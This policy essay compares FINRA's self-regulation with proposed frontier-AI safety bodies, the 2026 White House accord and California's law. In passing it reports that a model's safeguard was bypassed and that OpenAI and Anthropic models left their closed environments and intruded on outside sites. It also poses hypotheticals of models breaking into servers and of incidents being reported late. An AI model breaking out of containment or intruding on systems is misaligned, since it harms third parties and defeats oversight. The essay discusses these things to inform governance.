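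The SEC's list also included a version with competing SROs. Competition might keep each SRO responsive to its members, but each would have the most to lose if its largest members left. The SEC had already heard concerns that exchanges favored their key participants to keep them from leaving, and that trading might move to wherever standards were lowest.

Another option, a single SRO for all firms and markets, would have closed the gaps between regulators, but critics worried that it would lack expertise in particular markets. The SEC also listed a universal regulator from outside the industry, and regulating the industry directly with its own staff. Either would have ended members' formal control, but would also have lost much of the expertise and private money that make self-regulation attractive.

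The SEC had already tried direct regulation. Until 1983, brokers in the over-the-counter market could choose SEC supervision instead of joining the NASD. Near the end of the program, SEC staff were inspecting 600 such firms. The agency concluded that the program was an inefficient use of its resources and that fixing its weaknesses in rulemaking and data collection would cost more money, and Congress made NASD membership compulsory. This is fair evidence that direct supervision was expensive for an agency of that size, but it is little evidence of whether the SEC treated those firms more fairly than the NASD would have.

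### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, has based a constitutional challenge to FINRA on the complaint about accountability. According to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, FINRA accused the firm in 2019 of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' assets. In March 2022 a hearing panel ruled against Alpine, ordered it to stop and to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution, and barred it permanently. Alpine appealed within FINRA, and in October 2022 it sued.

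In April 2023, before the internal appeal had finished, FINRA began an expedited proceeding to expel Alpine. It had determined that the firm violated the cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times and charged over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions.

Alpine argued that FINRA could not lawfully expel it through expedited proceedings, whether FINRA is private or part of the government, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). If FINRA is private, in Alpine's view, the government has given it too much power, which violates the private nondelegation doctrine. Alpine argued alternatively that if FINRA is part of the government, the proceedings violate the Constitution's rules on appointing federal officers.

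The federal appeals court in Washington gave Alpine a partial, preliminary victory in November 2024. FINRA could keep prosecuting the firm, but it could not put an expulsion into effect until the SEC had reviewed it. The judges thought FINRA most likely lacked the power to expel a firm on its own, and they left the larger constitutional questions to the lower court. The SEC can cancel a fine years later, but a firm that closes after being expelled may not be able to reopen.

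One judge wanted to go further. He objected that the SEC doesn't control FINRA's investigations, prosecutions or first decisions, according to Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together*. The SEC would also find a large member's influence hardest to detect at those stages.

The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal on June 2, 2025. Cahill's *Supreme Court Declines to Review Alpine Securities Challenge* (2025) reports that, on the same day, FINRA proposed rule changes to give firms facing certain sanctions more time to seek SEC review. FINRA's rules now require SEC review before an expedited expulsion takes effect. This is the clearest recent case of a court strengthening a safeguard, although it covers only expulsion, the most drastic penalty.

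On April 23, 2026, Judge Beryl Howell ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight claims in Alpine's lawsuit. She held that FINRA is a private body under the SEC's authority, and that the SEC's power to review FINRA's rules and penalties is sufficient supervision. The remaining claim, that firms facing FINRA penalties have a right to a jury trial, would have to go directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Alpine's lawyer said the firm would appeal, as Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reports.

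If Alpine eventually won, the effect on capture would depend on the court's reasoning. A ruling that FINRA's officers are federal officers could shift their selection from members and the board to politicians or their appointees. A ruling that the SEC must supervise FINRA more closely would make it harder to punish a small firm unfairly. Neither ruling would necessarily make anyone review the cases that FINRA drops.

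Other challengers have done no better so far. InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) describes the case of Eric Smith, a firm owner who argued that FINRA had no power over him because he had never registered with it. A federal appeals court ruled against him but expressed doubts about deciding such cases without a jury, and in July 2026 it declined to rehear the case. Frank Black's separate constitutional suit failed in March 2026. His lawyers claim in Pacific Legal Foundation's *Court agrees FINRA is unconstitutional but dismisses case on timing* (2026) that the judge agreed with them on the substance, but they also write there that the court ran out of time to decide his arguments.

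The U.S. Supreme Court may get another chance to consider the issue. *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (Corso, 2026) reports that in October a broker penalized by FINRA asked the justices to hear his challenge to FINRA's power to impose fines through its own disciplinary process.

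## The safety bodies of competing AI developers

FINRA can threaten a firm's existence because federal law makes membership compulsory. No private body has such power over frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable of the day. These developers have one working safety association and plans for a stronger one, and several have made voluntary promises at the White House.

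### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum is a nonprofit industry association. Its members fund it and their representatives sit on its board, so it has no equivalent of FINRA's public governors. An executive director runs it with a small staff.

The founders opened membership to companies that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and contribute to the Forum's work. No company has to join. In July 2026 Elon Musk's xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Forum, according to TechCentral.

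The Forum publishes guidance on subjects such as testing models for dangerous capabilities. In October 2023 its founders and several philanthropists also committed more than $10 million to a fund for outside safety researchers.

The Forum's most practical function is probably to pass warnings between competitors. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. If one company discovers that a certain style of request gets its model to help with a biological weapon, the same style may work on other companies' models, and the agreement gives the company a way to warn them before somebody uses it.

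Nuclear operators share lessons through INPO in much the same way, but INPO also inspects and grades every plant. The Forum does not inspect its members or grade their models, and it cannot fine them or stop a release. A member that ignored its guidance would risk the other members' disapproval and perhaps its membership.

### Hassabis's proposal for a testing body

Interest in a stronger body grew after the US government intervened against Anthropic in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around a safeguard in Fable 5, one of Anthropic's newest models. The Commerce Department then placed Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity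 and accountability?*

Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was and complained that the government had no rules or protocol for such a case. In a milder case, OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted.

In July, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, published a plan to replace these improvised interventions with a regular procedure. He proposed a government-backed standards body modeled on FINRA. Independent technical experts would hold a majority of the seats on its board, and representatives of industry, the government and open-source developers would hold the rest. He wrote that the money would "likely mostly come from industry" because the body would need to hire excellent engineers and buy a lot of computing power, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic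 and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The body would test models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for deception and other dangers that arise when a model acts on its own. It would develop the tests with government agencies and the national laboratories.

At first, participation would be voluntary, and developers would hand over a model up to 30 days before release. Because 30 days was the maximum, the plan did not guarantee testers a full month. Hassabis hoped that companies would want to take part because being tested would mark them as important, which he called "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have".

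Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. This requirement would presumably need a law or other government order, since a private body can't keep a model out of a national market by itself. Developers would follow an organized process to fix flaws discovered after release.

The rules would cover frontier models from every country but exempt start-ups and academic systems. Hassabis did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. Some of these developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a trained model runs on, and nobody can recall a model once others have copied its weights.

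Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of 2026. The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed the plan, and Musk called it a good starting point. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in June for a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. He and Hassabis agreed that somebody should test models before release, but Amodei wanted the government to hold the authority.

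### The Treasury secretary's plan and the stalled order

The Trump administration was considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does, according to unnamed people quoted in Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). They said Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, and one said the president had not yet seen it. A White House official confirmed only that the administration was considering several proposals.

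The plan would have let Wall Street firms join the AI companies in setting AI safety standards, because banks feared that the new models would make cyberattacks easier. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator, which tests it would run, or what role the SEC would have. The SEC knows the brokerage business that FINRA polices, but has no comparable experience judging whether an AI model is dangerous.

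On August 4 the White House brought together OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the administration did not publish its rules, and some smaller developers were unhappy about this.

The federal route then stalled, and the accounts of why all come from unnamed people who spoke to the technology publication The Information. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, says that the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but that work on it stopped after Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, publicly objected. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) instead says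 that the order didn't win enough support inside the administration.

Both explanations could be true, since opposition from two of the country's largest technology companies may have discouraged officials. The White House reportedly then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

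According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three companies began their discussions before September 12, when Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate their testing and auditing. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a self-regulatory body based on Hassabis's idea.

That confirmation is the strongest evidence about the plan. The details come from The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Several other outlets repeated the details, but that doesn't make them more certain. Stan noted that her publication, The Next Web, had not verified the report.

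By this account, the companies tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. It would support outside pre-release testing of models and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also spell out what companies must do to keep the safety promises they have made, and certify independent auditors.

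With these tasks, the authority would mainly write standards and supervise inspections done by others. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some in the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up and favored more tests in addition to the center's. The group had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

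#### Possible leaders

The working group was discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. The people it considered for leadership posts included:

- Sriram Krishnan, until June a senior AI adviser in the Trump White House, who had said that "there will not be an FDA for AI"
- Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden
- Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state
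- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture capitalist

The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano. Barnes founded and runs METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the federal testing center.

ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that the companies had approached Krishnan about the chief executive's job and had also contacted Prabhakar. But the group had not contacted everyone on its list, and The Information's sources weren't sure that all the candidates were still under serious consideration. The list therefore shows only the sort of people the companies had in mind.

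#### Who would be inside

The founders had not decided who could join or on what terms. The authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, so it would also decide which companies it covered.

According to 李, the working group did not expect the first evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. These developers could come under the authority's standards later if their models became capable enough. Meta had joined the Frontier Model Forum in 2024, but Zuckerberg opposed industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thought each company should be responsible for its own products.

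The reported plan also left open what the authority could do to a company that failed an evaluation or refused to take part. The companies based the authority on FINRA, but without government backing it couldn't make developers join or stop them from releasing a model. It could publicly criticize a developer or refuse to certify an auditor.

The authority had apparently not launched by early December 2026. That month, the administration's AI task force reportedly chose the older Frontier Model Forum as its channel for communicating with the leading companies.

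### The White House accord

The companies had meanwhile made promises directly to the White House. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* lists Zuckerberg and Huang among the signatories. The accord didn't create a new regulator, which may have made it easier for the two men to accept.

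Each company promised four layers of checks:

1. It will monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and for breaking into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. A team inside the company will make sure that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls.
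4. An independent committee of the company's board will receive reports from all of them and see that the company acts on what they find.

The outside auditor would examine whether a company's controls work as intended. That is a narrower job than deciding whether a particular model is safe enough to release, which Hassabis wanted his testing body to do. A company might have an excellent system for detecting dangerous behavior and still choose to release a model that showed such behavior.

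The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and they accepted that writing the four layers into law might eventually make sense. For now, the accord has no penalties and no agency to supervise it. It doesn't set qualifications for auditors, specify what they must test, or require anyone to publish the results, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor.

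How much an auditor can find out will depend on what the company lets it see. Amodei had promised on September 12 that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's. The accord contains no similar requirement.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, so it might punish a developer that publicly promised an independent audit and never arranged one. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* presents this as a way to enforce the accord. But the FTC would have to decide to bring a case, and the promises are vague enough that a company could often argue it had kept them.

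#### The deadlines of December 3

The White House set up a task force to follow the accord, and the task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On December 3 it met with the companies to agree on dates. By then SpaceX had acquired xAI and was representing it.

CNA (2026) reported the dates from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
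|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls into effect |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

The companies must hire auditors by the end of December but have no deadline for completing an audit. They may also hire an auditor a month before they have the minimum standards for it to check. This could be useful if the auditor helps make the standards clear enough to test, but it would then be auditing against standards it helped write.

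The commitments are still not firm. The White House wrote that companies "will aim" to hold the board committee meetings by the deadline, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report calling the accord "nonbinding".

Faisal (2026), also drawing on Semafor's reporting, added in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies are due to submit plans for handling cybersecurity and biosecurity risks by the end of December, and that the task force would now communicate with them through the Frontier Model Forum. This would give the Forum a semi-official role for the first time, but no power over its members. It's unclear how the arrangement would work for a signatory outside the Forum, as xAI was in July.

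### What California requires by law

Developers can't opt out of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, a year before the accord. Its strictest duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

Such a company must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

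The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. That maximum is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered by these duties, and a far smaller share for the largest. The attorney general can also act if a company makes false statements about catastrophic risk.

The act as passed in 2025 requires less outside auditing than the accord does. A company must describe how it uses third parties to assess its risks and safeguards, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model, but it doesn't have to hire an independent auditor. The accord's signatories have promised to hire one, but nobody can fine them under the accord if they don't.

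### What happens to a developer that fails

| | Who takes part | Who governs or enforces | Who pays | What it can require | What happens to a company that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Developers that choose to join | Members' representatives | Members | Nothing about a model's safety | Colleagues' disapproval, perhaps loss of membership |
| Hassabis's proposal | Frontier developers, but not start-ups or academics | A board with an independent majority, backed by the government | Mostly industry | Voluntary tests at first, compulsory ones later | Later, no release in the US |
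| Bessent's plan (unnamed sources) | Undecided | A regulator reporting to the SEC | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Standards Authority (mostly unnamed sources) | Undecided | Leaders not yet chosen, no government oversight | Unclear | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Undecided |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Each company's own board committee | Each company | Four layers of checks, by promise only | No set penalty, possibly an FTC case |
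| California's act | Every developer above the thresholds | The state attorney general | The state pays for enforcement, companies for compliance | Published plans, risk summaries and incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |

Suppose a signatory's internal team discovers in February 2027 that a new model sometimes breaks into other companies' computers without being asked, but management wants to release it the following week. Under the accord, the team should tell the board committee, which should make sure the problem gets fixed. If the committee accepts a weak fix, the accord gives neither the auditor nor the task force the power to overrule it. The Forum could at most pass a warning to other developers.

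California could penalize the company if it broke its own published plan or misled the public about a catastrophic risk, but the act doesn't give the state the power to approve models before release. Hassabis's body could keep the model off the US market, but only after its tests became compulsory. Until then, the federal government could try to stop the release with export controls, as it did with Anthropic's models in June.

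## Whether AI safety bodies face the same risk

The AI safety bodies have almost no enforcement record. The Frontier Model Forum can't inspect or fine its members, and the Standards Authority had apparently not opened by early December 2026. Critics who expect capture base their prediction on the companies' incentives and on what happened in other industries. They don't cite a case in which an AI body punished one developer and excused another for the same conduct.

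Critics worry that the leading developers could write rules that mainly burden companies outside their group, or excuse one another's violations. Leniency is harder to notice than an unfair rule, because companies hurt by the rule will complain, while people endangered by an excused violation may never learn of it.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

The definition of a frontier developer determines who has to comply with the rules and, in most plans, who votes on them. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes starting with models trained on at least 10²⁶ computing operations, a level that only a handful of models on the market exceed. Thomas would let a government agency control the threshold and later replace it with a test of what models can do, because established developers would have an interest in drawing the boundary to suit themselves.

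Leading AI companies could benefit from rules that cover either more models or fewer. A low threshold would bring in small competitors, which would have to spend a much larger share of their budgets on the same tests. A definition with gaps would help the leaders, for example by leaving out models that a company uses only internally. Thomas would require those models to pass the tests too.

Thomas (2026) argued in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that compliance costs would not protect the leaders from competition, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power. This is convincing as long as the threshold for regulation stays high. If the rules ever covered companies that adapt somebody else's model for a small market, the argument would not apply to them.

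David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, thinks AI safety bodies would also risk capture by the largest companies. On November 30, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to build the next one. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" because it imposed "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for small custom models. But exempting every small model also has risks. Safety advocates worry about models that people can download and modify to remove most of the safeguards.

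Anthropic's own draft of a federal law is some evidence against Sacks's suspicion that the company wants to burden start-ups, because it would exempt nearly all of them. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the bill covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion.

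The draft seems more vulnerable to the second worry, leniency toward the leaders. The government could block a model only if it foresaw the model soon causing harm on the scale that California's act calls catastrophic, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge. These conditions would protect developers from hasty shutdowns like the one Anthropic suffered in June, but they would also prevent the government from stopping a model over smaller harms. The bill would also override some state laws on incident reports and outside evaluation.

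Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, said on CNBC that a small group of AI companies should not define the rules for everyone and that many other parties needed a say (Le360, 2026). Cohere would have to follow the rules its larger competitors wrote, so Gomez has a commercial interest in widening the group that writes them. But small brokers who wanted seats on FINRA's board had the same interest, and they also had good grounds for wanting them.

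Mark Zuckerberg goes further and opposes all industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Meta is a powerful company that can afford any test other companies could devise, and staying out would spare it their scrutiny.

### Tests that soon go out of date

A rule against stealing from customers can stay the same for decades, but a test of an AI model may be useless within a year. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations publication by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, says there is no settled science for assessing frontier models. Once models reach near-perfect scores on a test, it no longer distinguishes between them, and a certificate is little evidence about a system that keeps changing. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute.

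Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was very difficult to make the results of safety tests of AI models mean much outside the settings tested. Whoever writes the tests therefore has to make many judgments that outsiders can't easily check.

Some of those judgments would favor one kind of developer. Suppose a standard requires developers to block 99% of dangerous requests, and two developers each have a model that refuses 97%. The first offers its model only through its own website, where a separate filter catches 80% of the dangerous requests the model accepts. Together, the model and filter block 99.4%, so the first developer passes. The second developer fails because it publishes its model for anyone to download, and since users can remove a filter,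 the model has to meet the standard without one.

This difference is fair, because people who download the second model can use it without a filter. It would be unfair in a test of what happens if criminals steal a model, since the thieves could run the first developer's model without its filter too. A leading developer could gain an advantage by having the same allowance for filters written into both tests, and both would look reasonable to anyone who didn't know the details.

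Frequent changes make this harder to police. In April, Thomas suggested that minor changes, including updates to benchmarks, should take effect immediately, with the supervising agency able to suspend them. That would help the body keep up with the technology, but a new passing mark could hold back a competitor's model during its most profitable months, even if the agency later reversed the change. ASME's correction came too late to save Hydrolevel. The body could reduce the risk by first trying each new test on its members' existing models and publishing the results.

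Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose that neutral, non-industry sources pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", while industry pays for shared testing tools. This would remove the companies' most direct financial influence on the definitions. The people writing the specifications would still need the developers' help because, as the three acknowledge, most of the necessary expertise has moved into private companies.

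### Two late reports

A single rule can raise both worries. In a hypothetical case, an industry body requires developers to report a serious incident within 15 days of discovering it, the same deadline as California's law. A founding member finds that a model it was testing internally broke into another company's server. An outside developer's open-weight model, running on a customer's computers, also breaks into a company's server. The harm is about equal, and each developer reports its incident 40 days after discovering it.

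The outsider is less able to hide its incident. Its customer has records of what happened, and anybody, including the founder's engineers, can download the model and try to reproduce the break-in. Nobody outside the founder can run its unreleased model, so if the founder had said nothing, the body might never have learned of the incident unless the victim traced it.

Once both reports arrive, the body could treat the developers differently at several points.

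| Decision | Founding member | Outside developer | Record that would help explain the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the 15 days begin? | Day 30, when an internal review confirmed the break-in | Day 1, when the customer complained | The first internal message about the incident at each company |
| What must the developer hand over? | A summary, because full logs would reveal trade secrets | Full logs | Every request that investigators sent, narrowed or withdrew |
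| Does the body bring a formal case? | No, it sends a private warning | Yes | Staff memos on both cases, and the employers of everyone who took part |
| What is the penalty? | Extra testing at most | Public loss of its safety certificate | Penalties for earlier late reports |

The first decision could by itself end the case against the founder. If the clock started on day 30, the founder reported within ten days and broke no rule. A company needs time to work out what happened, but so does its competitor. A fair body would define "discovery" beforehand and start the clock at the same event for both.

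The body could defend the formal case against the outsider by saying that the founder had contained its model, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model. That difference could justify a stricter remedy, such as making the outsider warn every user it can reach, but it doesn't explain why only one of the two late reports is a violation.

If the body publicly withdrew the outsider's certificate, the outsider could lose most of its business customers before any appeal. It could argue to a supervising agency or a court that the penalty was excessive, but it would need the founder's file to show that the body had treated the founder more leniently. The founder has no reason to release that file, and the body could call it confidential.

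Secrecy would be a greater obstacle here than in finance. Nguyen and his co-authors point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset, but tests of frontier models soon would. If the founder's logs show a new way to attack computer networks, the government has good reason to keep them secret. An agency official with a security clearance could still read both files and say publicly whether the body had applied the same standard, without releasing the logs.

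Even a full comparison of these two cases would prove little. FINRA brings hundreds of cases a year, enough for researchers to look for a pattern. A body with a dozen members might handle two or three late reports a year, and it could probably find an innocent explanation for each difference in how it treated them. It would need to record its reasons at the time of each decision, because there will never be enough cases to detect any bias statistically later.

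Reports from outside evaluators would help if a developer stayed silent. Anthropic's draft bill would require evaluators registered with the Commerce Department to report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours. But if the founder had already contained its model, an evaluator might reasonably conclude that the danger was no longer imminent.

### Whether rivals would police one another

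Thomas argues for supervised self-regulation partly because of competition between developers. A developer that tests a model for longer releases it later and loses customers, so each has reason to cut corners unless all of them must follow the same rules. He also expects competitors to want those rules enforced. Because a given rule costs some developers more than others, he thinks at least one company will always benefit from its enforcement. He would add a legal duty for the body to enforce its rules and an agency that could act if it didn't.

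His argument is weaker when several members have broken the same rule. Barclays complained about other banks' LIBOR submissions while it was making false ones itself, and the banks' association let the practice continue. AI developers may already share this problem. Le360 noted that by September 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had left their closed environments and intruded on outside sites. Each company might want the other investigated, but neither would gain much from a rule that punished such incidents severely.

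Thomas thinks an AI body might have a dozen members, against more than 3,000 at FINRA, so an agency could watch each of them closely. But a dozen executives who meet regularly can trade favors more easily, and each knows their own company may be accused next. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, supports an AI body but thinks its small membership makes capture a particular concern. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), he proposes giving members no say over the threshold and making any compulsory scheme expire after five years unless Congress renews it.

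Thomas has become more cautious about the members' power. In April he wanted every member to have a seat on the board. By July he preferred elected industry seats and an independent majority of two or three. Electing the industry seats would make it harder for one company to push through rules that favored it. New independent governors would need the support of most industry governors and most sitting independent governors.

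This would produce governors whom the industry respects, but it would also let the industry reject its overseers. On a board with five industry governors and seven independents, three company representatives could block any candidate they expected to be strict. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy raise a related worry about FINRA that they call "composition drift", in which a board with a majority of public governors can still move away from the public's priorities as those governors' own conflicts of interest change.

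The possibility of a catastrophe gives developers a stronger reason to restrain one another than brokers have. Suppose four developers are each worth $500 billion, and releasing a model without full testing adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would ruin all four and do $5 trillion of damage to everyone else. Each such release costs each developer $0.5 billion on average, so if all four do it, each loses $2 billion. If an early release earns a developer only $1 billion, all four are better off stopping one another.

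When an early release earns $3 billion, however, each developer comes out $1 billion ahead by letting the others release early too, even though each release costs the rest of the world $5 billion on average. A developer can't lose more than it is worth. Thomas similarly thinks lawsuits won't deter developers enough, because a company ruined by a catastrophe couldn't pay for the damage.

The example also assumes that one accident would ruin every AI developer, as nuclear operators feared an accident at one plant would ruin them all. If the public blamed only the company responsible, the others might gain its customers. Nuclear operators also had inspectors from other utilities, a shared insurer and a federal regulator that could close a plant. AI developers have talked about setting up some of these, but they don't have them yet.

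### Who would supervise the supervisor of AI

When FINRA was founded, the SEC already existed to supervise it, but Congress or the president would have to provide a supervisor for an AI body. Thomas sees drawbacks in every candidate, including the SEC, which lacks the technical expertise. The Commerce Department has the federal testing center, which he would make the core of a new supervisor, but the department traditionally promotes industry's interests.

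Thomas also notes that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so any supervising agency will tend to follow the party in power. He concludes that a private board would be more independent than an agency. But a supervising agency would still approve the board's rules, so a large developer that failed to persuade the board could still lobby the White House.

In an August 2026 article, the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warns against copying FINRA. If one private body wrote standards, investigated developers, judged disputes and could keep a model off the market, courts would probably insist on close government control. That would bring the delays self-regulation was meant to avoid, but looser control would give a private group public power without accountability. Cato points to the SEC's history. In the 1930s its chairman, William O. Douglas,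 described government as keeping a shotgun behind the door, but in 1975 Congress greatly expanded the agency's authority over SROs.

Cato would divide the work among several private bodies. A body for cybersecurity might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. The federal testing center would define which models count as frontier models and set minimum standards. Either only the government could block a release or impose a serious penalty, or a private body's decision to do so would take effect only after prompt independent review by an agency.

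A developer would then have to influence several bodies to control the whole system. But if bodies competed for the same work, developers could choose the most lenient one. Cato recognizes this danger and hopes the minimum standards would limit it. Its plan deals better with the unfair exclusion of an outsider, which the government would review, than with an evaluator that quietly passes a leading developer's model.

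Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026) that no version of FINRA would be lawful. He says that people who exercise real executive power must be appointed as the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires, usually with the Senate's consent, and that FINRA's officials are not. His organization had already made this argument in a brief filed a few weeks earlier in a case against the SEC. A federal judge rejected Alpine's broader challenge to FINRA in April, but higher courts may still take up the question.

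If Morgan is right, the officials who charge developers would owe their jobs to the president. That would make them more accountable to voters, but it might not make them fairer, since the largest developers have better access to the White House than a small open-weight developer does.

### What antitrust law allows

The plans for an AI body include some conduct that antitrust law exists to prevent. According to Le360, Hassabis suggested that the body he proposed could start a coordinated slowdown if understanding of the risks fell behind the technology. If three developers agreed to delay their next models by six months, none would lose customers to the others, and all could keep selling their old models without the cost of launching new ones. The delay might prevent a disaster, but a cartel that wanted higher profits could make the same agreement.

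The appeals court that condemned Allied's conduct in the conduit case held that the "objective validity" of a restraint was no defense, so AI developers can't be sure that a real danger would excuse a joint delay. Each can safely postpone its own model without consulting the others. Warning a competitor about a security weakness probably carries little antitrust risk because it doesn't limit what anyone sells, but agreeing on release dates carries much more.

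Sacks has raised the prospect of an AI cartel and urged each company to act alone, even if that means slowing its own development. Le360 considers this unlikely given the money invested in the leading companies. A company that slows down alone also bears all the disadvantages of doing so, which is the problem common rules are supposed to solve.

Thomas wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for safety coordination. Until then, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government enlist companies for national needs, to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust liability.

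An antitrust exemption would remove a risk for honest developers, but it could also take away an outsider's best protection. Hydrolevel and Carlon both won their cases under antitrust law. A Standards Authority without government oversight would have no agency to hear complaints, so the possibility of a similar lawsuit would be one of the few checks on it. If Congress exempted "safety coordination" without defining it, the founders might argue that the exemption covered refusing to certify a competitor's model. A narrower exemption could protect shared testing, incident warnings and pauses that an agency had approved, while still allowing lawsuits over the exclusion of competitors.

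Antitrust law does much less to stop the largest members from being lenient with one another. A competitor can sue over lost sales, but people endangered by an incident the members overlooked were not harmed by reduced competition. They would need a regulator, a safety law or an ordinary suit for damages after the harm occurs.

### Evaluators who need the developers' cooperation

Outside evaluators could catch what the members overlook, but only if they can risk offending a developer. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare the present arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their bonds. Developers also decide what evaluators may see. They grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements.

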